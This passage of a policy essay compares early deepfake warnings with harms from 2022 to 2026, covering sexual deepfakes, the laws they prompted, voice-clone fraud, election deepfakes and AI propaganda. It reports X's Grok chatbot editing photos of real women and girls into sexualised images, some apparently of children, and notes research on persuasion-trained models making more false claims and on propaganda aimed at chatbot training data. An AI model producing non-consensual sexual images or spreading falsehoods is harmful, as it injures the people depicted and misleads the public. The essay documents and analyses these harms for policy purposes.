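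Surveys can reach victims who are not public figures. In Ofcom's poll of June 2024, 43 per cent of people aged 16 and over thought they had seen a deepfake in the previous six months. Among the adults who thought so, 14 per cent said they had seen a sexual one. Of those, 64 per cent said it showed a celebrity or public figure, 15 per cent someone they knew, and 6 per cent themselves. About 17 per cent thought it showed someone under 18.

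Multiplying the shares (0.43 × 0.14 × 0.06) suggests that about 0.4 per cent of adults had seen a sexual deepfake of themselves. In a survey of 2,000 people that would be seven respondents, too few for a reliable national estimate. The question also misses anyone who appears in a deepfake but has never seen it, and it relies on respondents to recognise deepfakes, which is becoming harder. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* describes the spread on X of real photographs altered only slightly, without the subject's consent.

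Internet Matters, a British charity, found in 2023 that 10 per cent of children aged 13 to 16 had experienced a fake nude image themselves or knew someone who had. If one pupil in a class of 30 is a victim, all 30 could truthfully answer yes, so the figure is a better measure of how familiar the problem is than of how many victims there are. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated, from surveys in 11 countries that asked children about pictures of themselves, that at least 1.2 million children had had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. That is the most direct measure of child victims so far, though it can include only children who know it happened and are willing to tell an interviewer.

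Research on "nudification" services, the successors to DeepNude, mostly measures traffic. Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. In 2025 the publication Indicator found an average of 18.5 million visitors a month to 85 sites. Neither number shows how many visitors made images or whom the images showed. The two counts used different lists of sites, so they don't show that demand fell. A 2024 study of 20 such sites, led by the computer scientist Cassidy Gibson, found that most explicitly advertised undressing women.

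At the end of December 2025 the same ability reached X, a mainstream social network. Users found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs in other people's posts, and they asked it to put women and girls in bikinis or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that 23,000 appeared to show children.

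The Center's definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear and underwear, and its researchers did not check whether the person had consented or whether the original picture was already revealing. The total is therefore an upper limit on the abuse, and the actual number is probably much lower. The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That range does not account for mistakes in judging age. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and announced further restrictions a few days later.

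The strictest counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed. In September 2023 its analysts examined a dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. They assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Existing law applied because Parliament had extended the ban on indecent photographs of children in 1994 to cover "pseudo-photographs", which are realistic images made by computer.

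In 2025 the Foundation confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, compared with 13 in 2024. These numbers depend partly on where analysts looked, but extra searching is unlikely to explain a 260-fold rise in one year. Better video generators also became available over the same period.

### Who had named children

In 2018, Chesney and Citron described a Discord user's fake video of a girl from his high school. Vice had also reported similar fakes on Reddit. Yet in 2024 Ofcom remarked that schoolchildren making nude fakes of one another was "something that would have been difficult to imagine not long ago".

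Official bodies also named children as possible victims, though less often and later. The 2020 joint report by Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol described offenders forging sexual images of a child to coerce the child. WeProtect Global Alliance, which had 98 member governments, stated in its *Global Threat Assessment 2021* (2021) that investigators did not commonly encounter deepfakes and computer-generated images in child abuse cases, but that offenders might start to use them more. It cited a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had made 100,000 pornographic fakes of real women and girls in 2020.

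This was probably an accurate description of 2021. The alliance was more concerned about "capping", in which offenders coerce children into sexual acts on camera and record them. An Australian police centre attributed 60 to 70 per cent of its victim identification referrals to capping. The Internet Watch Foundation was confirming AI images in 2023, so the lead time on them was less than two years.

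Earlier in the assessment, the alliance noted that many countries had no defined legal position on child abuse material that was not photographic. It expected this gap to matter more as offenders turned to computer-generated imagery. This was the most practical point for a legislator, because a ministry could have acted on it without knowing which software offenders would use.

The alliance published a survey of 5,302 people aged 18 to 20 in 54 countries, of whom 29 per cent said that somebody had shared sexual images of them without permission when they were children. The question covered sharing by other children as well as by adults. But the alliance's passage on deepfakes covers how child abusers produce material and doesn't mention classmates. No known official assessment from before 2022 described pupils making sexual fakes of one another, as happened in 2023 at schools in Almendralejo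 in Spain and Westfield in New Jersey.

### The laws and what prompted them

Legislators have gradually moved from punishing people who share sexual deepfakes to punishing those who make them and, most recently, to banning the tools. The table lists the main steps.

| Law | Date | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | July 2019 | Sharing or selling fake nude or sexual images | Offender must intend to coerce, harass or intimidate |
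| South Korea | June 2020 | Sharing, or making in order to share | Making for private use |
| Minnesota | 2023 | Sharing | Making without sharing |
| England and Wales | January 2024 | Sharing or threatening to share | Making without sharing |
| South Korea, amended | October 2024 | All making, and knowingly possessing or viewing | Operators abroad are hard to prosecute |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | May 2025 | Publishing or threatening to publish; platforms must remove images on request | Making without publishing |
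| England and Wales | February 2026 | Making, or asking someone else to make | Applies to images of adults; older law covers children |
| Minnesota | Approved May 2026 | Nudification technology | The House version exempted tools needing substantial human input |
| EU AI Act, amended | December 2026 | AI systems for making sexual images without consent, or child abuse images | Operators outside Europe are hard to reach |

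New South Wales acted before the Reddit forum existed. In August 2017, the state made it a crime to share intimate images without consent, including altered ones. Noelle Martin, an Australian law student, was among those who got the law changed. She had campaigned for it after discovering that strangers had used ordinary photo editing to put her face into pornography.

In England, by contrast, Parliament's 2015 ban on "revenge porn" expressly excluded pictures that were sexual only because somebody had altered them. The drafters had evidently considered images that put one person's face on another's body and decided not to cover them.

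#### Virginia and South Korea

Virginia's law of 2019 comes closest to a response to early warnings. Legislators extended the state's 2014 revenge porn law to cover fake images with recognisable faces. No local scandal is known to have prompted the change. The DeepNude app appeared only eight days before it took effect, and Deeptrace published its count that autumn, so neither can have been the cause. The remaining possible influences are press reports, which began in December 2017, and the arguments of scholars such as Citron, but no known document shows a legislator relying on either. In October 2019, California gave victims a right to sue, alongside its law on election deepfakes.

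South Korea legislated on deepfakes after a scandal and a public campaign. From 2019 journalists, two of them students, exposed Telegram chat rooms where men traded sexual videos that they had blackmailed women and girls into making. A petition for action reached 100,000 signatures in February 2020, which obliged the National Assembly to consider it. On 5 March the Assembly passed a clause on deepfakes that met only a small part of the petitioners' demands. Under the clause, making a fake was a crime only if the maker intended to distribute it.

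That condition was still in force in August 2024, when reporters found more Telegram groups, including one with about 220,000 members, where users submitted photographs of women and received fake nudes. Many groups concentrated on a particular school or university, and police figures show that about four in five of that year's suspects were teenagers. On 26 September, the Assembly removed the condition and made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. Deeptrace had reported in 2019 that a quarter of the women it identified on pornographic sites were South Korean singers, but legislators did not remove the condition until five years later, when victims turned up in schools across the country.

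#### England and Wales

Expert advice had more influence in Britain. In 2019 the government asked the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, to review the law on intimate images. In July 2022 the Commission recommended that the offence of sharing such images should include altered ones, and Parliament made that change in the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act matches the recommendation closely enough that the Commission very likely influenced it. The Commission was analysing the law on existing abuse, and campaigners had pressed for the review, so it was not a foresight exercise.

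The Commission had advised against making it an offence to create such an image without sharing it. Parliament made it an offence anyway in June 2025, after a campaign by victims, women's groups and Charlotte Owen, a member of the House of Lords who introduced her own bill. The law therefore resulted from the campaign, not from expert advice. The government took almost eight months to bring the offence into force. Ministers promised to do so in January 2026, during the Grok scandal, which probably determined the timing, and the offence took effect on 6 February.

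#### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In the United States, it is unusually easy to trace how a victim's case led to a law. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on deepfakes in late 2023, the opening statement listed general dangers, then turned to AI-generated pornographic images from a few weeks earlier. That autumn, a classmate made fake nudes of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and Snapchat left them up for months until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act with Senator Amy Klobuchar in June 2024, using Berry's case as the main example, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

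The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether real or fake. Its second part addresses Berry's difficulty with Snapchat by requiring platforms that host users' posts to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal procedure, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

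A platform risks a penalty for leaving up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith. A cautious company will therefore remove almost anything that someone complains about. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this abuse, supported the criminal offence but warned that people could misuse the removal procedure to censor lawful posts. The Act also does not ban making such images. Megan Hurley, a victim who reported the images of her to the police and the FBI, told a Minnesota House of Representatives committee that there was "no path to justice for us".

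#### Minnesota's early bill

Minnesota had considered a law before Virginia did. In 2018 Eric Lucero, a Republican representative who worked in cybersecurity, proposed making it a crime to alter a picture or recording to harm, defraud or maliciously misrepresent someone. He told a Minnesota House of Representatives committee that this was "something we definitely need to get ahead of". Jamie Becker-Finn, a Democrat, worried that the bill's broad wording would catch people who made jokes and memes. Lucero agreed that legislators had to narrow the wording. The committee put the bill aside for possible inclusion in a larger one.

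He tried again on 17 January 2019 with a similar bill, Minnesota Legislature's *HF 103* (2019). A committee recommended it on 20 February 2020, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Judiciary Finance and Civil Law Division Committee Minutes* (2020), but it never became law.

The House website has a copy of Chesney and Citron's Lawfare post, which committee members probably received with HF 103. The copy describes Citron as a 2019 MacArthur Fellow, so it dates from late 2019 or later. That fits the February 2020 hearing, but no known filing record confirms the connection. This copy can't have inspired HF 103, because Lucero introduced the bill in January 2019. The post itself appeared eleven months before the bill, so Lucero could have drawn on it, but no known document shows that he did, and he was already proposing a similar crime by March 2018. At most, the copy gave committee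 members a reason to support a bill they were already considering, which is weak evidence of influence.

The post would not have directed them mainly to sexual images either. It warns about fake sex videos and blackmail, but most of it concerns national security and democracy. It cites Allen and Chan's Belfer Center report for a scenario in which spies leak stolen documents together with forged ones. The House's analyst, Johnson (2020), explained deepfakes to members in *Bill Summary H.F. 103* as a way to make celebrities and politicians appear to say or do things.

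The wording had the same emphasis. HF 103 applied only if the altered picture made it look as though the subject had consented. It might well not have covered pornographic videos labelled as fake, although these were the most common kind.

Minnesota's 2023 law covers images altered to appear to show someone naked or in a sexual act, whether or not deception is involved. Johnson and Davis (2023) note in *Act Summary Chapter 58* that it closely resembles the state's revenge porn laws. Its sponsor, Zack Stephenson, presented it to a Minnesota House of Representatives committee together with a ban on election deepfakes, borrowing from California and Texas. By then, other states' statutes were a more useful model than any forecast.

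Victims who could not use that law then pressed for one against the tools. FOX 9's *Nudification deepfake tech could be banned in MN under new proposed bill* reports that a first bill, with damages of at least $500,000 for each unlawful use, failed when House and Senate negotiators could not pass the larger package containing it. The House approved the next version 132 to 1, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Minnesota House Passes Bill Targeting AI “Nudification” Technology; Senate Action Pending*. It became law in May 2026 and, according to RubicOnline's *New Minnesota law targets harmful AI deepfakes*, bans hosting or operating such tools and lets victims sue the companies behind them.

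#### The European ban

The European Commission proposed in March 2022 that every member state make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent. The proposal came before the public had image generators and was not a response to any single scandal. It became part of a directive on violence against women in 2024, and governments have until June 2027 to write it into national law.

The ban on nudification apps took much less time. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to change the AI Act, which mainly delayed and simplified some of its requirements, did not include one. The European Parliament and the member states added it after the Grok images. The ban also covers AI systems that make child abuse material, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. Most of the warnings between 2018 and 2021 were about hobbyists, stalkers and criminal gangs using tools from obscure websites, whereas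 in the Grok case one large company supplied the software, the photographs and the audience.

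## 2022 to 2026: fraud, election deception and influence campaigns compared with the warnings

Most reports from 2017 to 2020 gave more space to deception than to sexual images. They described impostors on calls, forged news that moves markets, doctored recordings released just before a vote, and machine-written propaganda. All of these have now happened in some form. Fraud has caused measurable losses, but nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a national election.

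### Impostors at work

In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller asked him to send 220,000 euros (the 243,000 dollars mentioned earlier) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. The caller rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. By then the firm's head had noticed that no reimbursement had arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, so he refused.

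The evidence that the criminals used AI comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which told the Wall Street Journal about the case. The director had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. But nobody published a recording, so outsiders can't rule out that a skilled mimic made the call.

The Arup case is better documented. A finance employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing until a video call that appeared to include several familiar colleagues. The employee then made fifteen transfers to five local accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police said that the criminals had prepared the video from public footage. The people on the screen gave orders but held no real conversation, and the criminals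 sent later instructions by text message.

That was a simpler trick than the warnings had described. In his 2020 study of finance, Bateman expected criminals to swap faces live, and Brundage and colleagues had imagined a machine that could hold a conversation. The Arup criminals needed only a junior employee who would not interrupt senior colleagues. A company that had prepared for either version would still have been protected, because the defence, checking the caller's identity, is the same. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive and asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days before, and the caller hung up.

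In mid-2025, according to a State Department cable, someone used AI to impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The impostor was much like the one in Allen and Chan's scenario, but used voice and text messages instead of a video call. No harm is known to have resulted.

### Calls from relatives

A case from January 2023 closely matches the sham kidnappings described in Chesney and Citron's paper. Jennifer DeStefano of Arizona heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing on the phone. A man demanded $1 million, then $50,000. She reached her daughter before paying anything, and told a Senate subcommittee in June that she had never doubted the voice. In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission warned the public about cloned voices in family emergency scams.

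Nobody established whether DeStefano's callers used a voice-cloning tool, or which one. Criminals were running this scam long before voice cloning existed. They had a stranger cry over a bad phone line, and frightened parents believed it, so a victim's certainty is weak evidence that the callers cloned a voice.

The official remedies mostly do not depend on detecting synthetic voices. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word. Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most individuals whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000, and victims do not have to prove that the voice was synthetic.

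### What the FBI counted

The 2025 edition of the FBI's annual report on internet crime was the first to cover AI separately. It recorded 22,364 complaints referring to AI, with losses above $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. These made up about 2 per cent of all 1,008,597 complaints and 4 per cent of the $20.877 billion in total losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

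These figures depend on what victims wrote in their complaints. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI counted complaints that "referenced AI" and said the true numbers could be higher. A victim fooled by a perfect clone has no reason to mention AI. Some victims may also wrongly blame AI because they find it easier to blame a machine than a persuasive stranger. Overcounting is probably the smaller error, because most people who lose money to a fake profile or a well-written message never learn what produced it.

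Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI losses, leaving about $261 million for everything else, including scams in which criminals impersonate company directors or grandchildren. The FBI put all losses from business email compromise, in which criminals trick staff into making payments, at $3 billion. Even if the whole $261 million came from business email compromise, AI would have featured in less than a tenth of those losses. The crime the early reports described most vividly does happen, but criminals still make most of the money with older methods.

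None of Bateman's ten scenarios was an investment scam. Many investment scams combine the private and public forgeries that he treated separately. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI lists fake social profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents, and videos of public figures or loved ones among the criminals' methods. In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a scheme that took about $46 million from men in several countries. The gang posed online as attractive women, used face swaps on video calls, and steered the men towards a fake cryptocurrency platform.

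| Fraud | Closest early warning | Lead time | What the warning missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy firm, March 2019 | Brundage and colleagues: cloned voices for automated phishing | 13 months | A criminal made the calls in person and improvised |
| Relatives' voices, widely reported from early 2023 | Chesney and Citron: sham kidnappings | About four and a half years | Almost nothing |
| Arup, January 2024 | Bateman: payment fraud on a video call | Three and a half years | The criminals used prepared footage, not a live face swap |
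| Investment scams, first counted for 2025 | None among Bateman's ten scenarios | None | The largest recorded losses |

Bateman's fear that data on these frauds would come too late was justified. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit asked banks to put a special code in their suspicious activity reports when they thought a case involved deepfakes. The FBI published its first figures in April 2026, almost six years after his study.

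### The market panic

On the morning of 22 May 2023, several Twitter accounts, some with paid verification badges, posted a picture of black smoke beside a building that they said was the Pentagon. The Dow Jones index fell about 80 points (about a quarter of 1 per cent) between 10.06 and 10.10 and had recovered by 10.13, according to CNN. At 10.27, after prices had recovered, the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

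The false Associated Press message of 2013 had cut the index by about 1 per cent. Allen and Chan had expected forged media to make such an attack worse. The 2023 attack used a forged picture but not a hijacked news account, and its effect was about a quarter as large. This is weak evidence, because it was one small move on one morning and traders were also following negotiations over the US debt limit that day.

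Other false reports also moved markets using only text. In January 2024 someone took over the X (formerly Twitter) account of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, and falsely announced that it had approved funds that hold bitcoin. Bitcoin's price rose by more than $1,000 and then dropped by more than $2,000. In April 2025 a false headline about a pause in American tariffs added more than $2 trillion to the value of shares within minutes, until the White House denied it. Traders reacted to the apparent source and to news they were already waiting for, and a forged picture would have added little.

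Bateman judged that forged media posed no serious threat to healthy markets, and that judgement has held. He made an exception for a country already in a financial crisis, but there has been no clear test of it.

### Recordings on the eve of a vote

The Slovak case of 2023 closely fits Chesney and Citron's idea of a decisional chokepoint. Two days before the election, an audio recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Both denied it, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak law bars the media and politicians from discussing the campaign in its last 48 hours, which made it harder to expose the fake. Facebook's rule on manipulated media covered only video.

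Robert Fico's party beat Šimečka's by about 23 per cent of the vote to 18, and some commentators called this the first election that a deepfake had decided. For the recording to have changed the order of the parties, about one voter in 40 would have had to switch directly from Šimečka to Fico, and no known survey shows such a switch. Exit polls had put Šimečka ahead, but the recording can't explain the gap between those polls and the count, because it had already spread when voters answered them. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in 2024 that existing distrust of the media, together with false stories spread by politicians themselves, better explains why people believed the recording.

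The New Hampshire robocall is the clearest case of official action. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, between 5,000 and 25,000 people received a call that used a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice to tell Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to produce the recording. Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes.

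On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law, so callers need the recipient's consent. The ruling came eighteen days after the robocall, which is very fast for a regulator, but the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls the previous November. The robocall probably sped up a decision already under way.

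The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, not for cloning a voice. The telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. He had said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

In the third case, a fake news bulletin appeared on Facebook days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, showing the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Meta took it down, and she won with 63 per cent of the vote. The warnings were right about the timing in all three cases, but the targets in Ireland and New Hampshire won anyway.

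### Counting election deepfakes

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known count with the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024. They examined all 78 deepfakes that Wired magazine had collected from elections around the world that year and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some campaigns had translated a candidate's speech, for example, and others had made obvious satire.

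For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, using an actor, a voice impersonator or a photo editor, would not have been expensive. They argued that misinformation depends on demand, because people accept weak evidence for what they already believe, and that cheaper forgeries do little to raise that demand. They also cited the News Literacy Project, an American charity, which had found ordinary edits about seven times as often as AI content in the year's false election posts.

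The result depends on Wired's collection, which covers cases journalists noticed and includes few private messages. Judging intent is also partly subjective. But the collection has only 78 cases worldwide, so it would have to be very unrepresentative for the true number to be very large.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, instead looked for AI content that had spread widely and compared election results with what polls had predicted. In May 2024 it reported AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, with no clear sign that this had changed any result. In September it counted 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* (2024) summarised the institute's findings on the European elections as almost no evidence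 of an impact. The institute's review of the American election in November reached a similar but more guarded conclusion, because there was too little data on how voters behaved.

Some of the most visible synthetic media of 2024 deceived nobody. NPR (2024) reported that the Indonesian party Golkar used a synthetic video of the dead dictator Suharto to endorse its candidates, and that a party official posted it himself. The early reports mostly described forgers who hid their identities, and included little about parties using the tools under their own names.

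### The American midterms of 2026

In 2024 most American campaigns avoided AI tools. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024), based on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns, found only a handful of candidates using them. Three of the companies said campaigns would buy their products only if the public never found out.

That reluctance had largely gone two years later. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) found that at least 164 advertisements had used AI by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent on them, up from 33 advertisements and about $20 million in May. The researchers counted an advertisement if it carried an AI disclaimer, the press or the tracking company AdImpact had reported AI in it, or their own coders suspected AI use and the team confirmed it. The method misses subtle uses, so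 the totals are minimums, and part of the growth may come from more searching.

By mid-October the Wesleyan count had reached 220 advertisements, with at least $137 million spent on them, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a final figure from Poynter of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. That ratio implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on AI advertisements in 2024, a total so low that trackers probably missed some spending. The 2026 total is still less than 2 per cent of the $10.8 billion that AdImpact projected in 2025 for all political advertising in the cycle.

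Republican candidates and groups paid for 80 per cent of the advertisements in Wesleyan's September list, and Deck later put their share at 90 per cent. In the September list, 69 per cent of the advertisements had no disclaimer. No federal law required one, and state laws vary. Texas bans deceptive election deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, but on 9 September, eight weeks before the vote, Walker (2026) was already discussing a deepfake from the Texas Senate race in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. Texas legislators had targeted last-minute forgeries, but campaigns also ran AI material early and openly.

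James Talarico, the Democrat in that race and one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the tools. The party that bought most of the AI advertisements lost heavily, but this is weak evidence of the advertisements' effect, because nobody knows how those candidates would have done without them. Open Measures' *After the Vote* reports that researchers who monitor online extremism saw heightened tension but no disruptive activity after the election.

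### Do liars collect their dividend?

Chesney and Citron claimed that a politician gains by calling a true report fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They showed participants real scandals and varied the politician's response. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologizing or staying silent, among both supporters and opponents. This held when participants had read about the scandal, but the denial had little effect when they had watched a video of it.

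The liar's dividend exists, but in these experiments it was largely missing for video, the kind of evidence the theory was about. That result may not last, because the researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was common, and a politician's denial should become more plausible as people see more fakes.

The other claim was that public education makes the problem worse. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested this in two experiments published in 2022. Participants who read a warning about deepfakes got no better at spotting manipulated political videos, but became more likely to think real ones were fake. An earlier British experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, with 2,005 people, used the BuzzFeed video of the forged Obama. About one in six believed Obama had said the words, but about a third were unsure, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in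 news on social media. This evidence suggests that deepfakes create doubt more often than false belief.

Cases outside the laboratory are mixed. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed two damaging recordings as AI-generated. Independent analysts thought that at least one was genuine, and the government moved him to another ministry within weeks. In September 2025 President Trump said a video of a bag falling from a White House window was probably AI, although his staff had already confirmed it. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that election officials are mainly concerned about inaccurate AI content and its possible effect on public trust in voting.

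### Influence campaigns and machine-written propaganda

A surrender video like the one Stein proposed in 1995 appeared in March 2022 with the roles reversed, when hackers posted a fake video of Zelensky on a Ukrainian television channel's website. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release this kind of forgery, and Zelensky replied with a genuine video almost at once. The fake face was badly made, so the warning may not have been necessary, but it told viewers what to expect and committed the government to a quick reply.

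Since then state propagandists have used AI mainly to produce more text and pictures. In September 2024 the US intelligence agencies called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". Some of Russia's best-known videos that autumn were staged with real people, including one in which a supposed Haitian immigrant boasted of voting several times in Georgia.

Chessen's 2017 report made several claims about machine propaganda that researchers have since tested.

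Two studies support his argument about cost. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russian-backed site posing as an American news outlet, which began using OpenAI's models in September 2023. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them as persuasive as before. Josh Goldstein and colleagues compared articles by GPT-3 with real covert propaganda from Russia and Iran in an experiment with 8,221 Americans. About 24 per cent of people who read nothing agreed with the propagandists' main claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the original articles and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's versions. GPT-3 was already out of date when they published in 2024.

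The warning about tailored messages has been less accurate. Chessen thought that a system with enough data on a person could find the message to move them. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British participants. Giving a model personal information about the participant added well under one percentage point to its persuasive effect. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to half, mostly because it made more factual claims, and the more persuasive models also made more false claims. The danger therefore lies more in a model's ability to produce many arguments than in its use of personal data. However, participants had agreed to hold a conversation, and few voters would choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a propagandist.

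Chessen also predicted that machines would end up sending propaganda to other machines. A Russian network known as Pravda published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had few human readers, and some researchers think its purpose is to get into the material that chatbots learn from or search. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time. A later academic test found a rate of about 5 per cent, mostly on obscure questions where the chatbots could find little else. The rates probably differ because NewsGuard asked only about known falsehoods from the network.

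AI has so far made propaganda much cheaper to write, but it has not made finding readers much cheaper. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company that had used its models, and said that none had gained a meaningful audience by doing so. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and it sees the text its customers generate better than it sees where the text goes.

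### Why the measured effect on elections is small

One explanation is that the warnings were exaggerated. The evidence from Kapoor and Narayanan supports this, and so does the only national election that a court has annulled over online manipulation. Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign and undeclared money, but deepfakes played no important part. Most political messages have very little effect. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American campaign in 59 experiments, and found that seeing one changed a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. A forecaster who started from that research would have expected a forged advertisement to have little effect too.

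Another explanation is that the warnings worked. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* counts sixteen states with laws on AI in campaigns before the 2024 vote, and describes the federal Election Assistance Commission's toolkit for election officials. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the election. Nobody knows how many of those requests were for jokes, or how many people then used another generator.

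The 2026 midterms are a rough test of whether official measures had been limiting the harm. If they had, the harm should have grown that year, because AI advertising multiplied, most of it had no label, and courts had struck down several state laws. Cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had also weakened, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026). No large effect on voters has come to light so far, which is evidence against the idea that laws and agencies were the main protection. It is weaker evidence against the idea that public wariness was the main protection, since voters in 2026 had seen far more fakes than voters in 2020.

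The remaining explanation is that researchers can't measure the effect. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points for a party on 20 per cent, so it would miss a forgery that moved one voter in 100. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that its own database of AI election content and three others each held fewer than 100 examples a few months before the 2024 vote. A team at Purdue University had almost 500, going back to 2017, but even that collection was far from representative. These collections mostly miss voice messages and private chats, where Bateman expected the worst frauds.

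The measurement problem makes small effects hard to assess, but a deepfake that had moved five voters in 100 overnight would have shown up somewhere in several years of polls and results. The prediction of a forged recording that "tips" an election was therefore exaggerated, at least for contests that were not extremely close. The experiments suggest that a separate warning, that synthetic media would slowly wear down trust in recordings, was the better one.

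### Foresight papers that arrived after the harm

Some official foresight bodies examined the misuse of synthetic media in detail only after generative AI had spread. In April 2024 Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, published a scenario for the following five years in which most people cannot tell real from fake. Its *Sense-making Futures* (2024) describes a future in which fake videos of chief executives' press conferences shake stock markets, public figures dismiss real evidence against them, and a "certainty sector" of businesses sells reliable information.

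The fake press conference resembled Allen and Chan's 2017 market panic scenario, and the dismissed evidence was an example of the liar's dividend described in 2018. The Arup fraud had become public two months earlier, yet the brief mentions neither criminals who impersonate a colleague or relative to get money nor sexual deepfakes. It treated synthetic media as a problem of knowledge, as Allen and Chan had, although the two best-documented harms by then were theft and abuse. Another of the centre's 2024 papers ranked 35 possible disruptions, with "people cannot tell what is true and what is not" first.

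The British paper covers more of what had already happened. *The Future of Synthetic Media*, published in November 2024 by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, summarises interviews about the next three to five years. The forum brings together the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. The paper lists non-consensual sexual images, child abuse material, fraud against people and companies, political deepfakes, and false advertisements. British police, banks and charities were already dealing with most of these. The interviewees expected synthetic media to become harder to recognise and easier to make, which few people would have disputed by then.

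The DRCF's paper came late, but it could still help officials decide who should act. It explained which DRCF members had powers over which harm, from Ofcom's duties under the Online Safety Act to the Financial Conduct Authority's interest in false financial promotions. However, the DRCF presented the paper as a record of other people's views, not as policy, and gave no order of priority. Its members promised to follow the technology, keep talking to those involved, and consider synthetic media where relevant to their work.

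## Why some warnings changed decisions and others did not

The DRCF's 2024 paper came from regulators with legal powers that most earlier forecasters lacked, but it committed them to little more than following the subject. A warning can therefore reach a body with power and still change nothing. Whether it changes decisions might also depend on its quality, the cost of the remedy, legal limits on restricting speech, pressure from victims or companies, or a well-timed scandal.

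### Eight warnings compared

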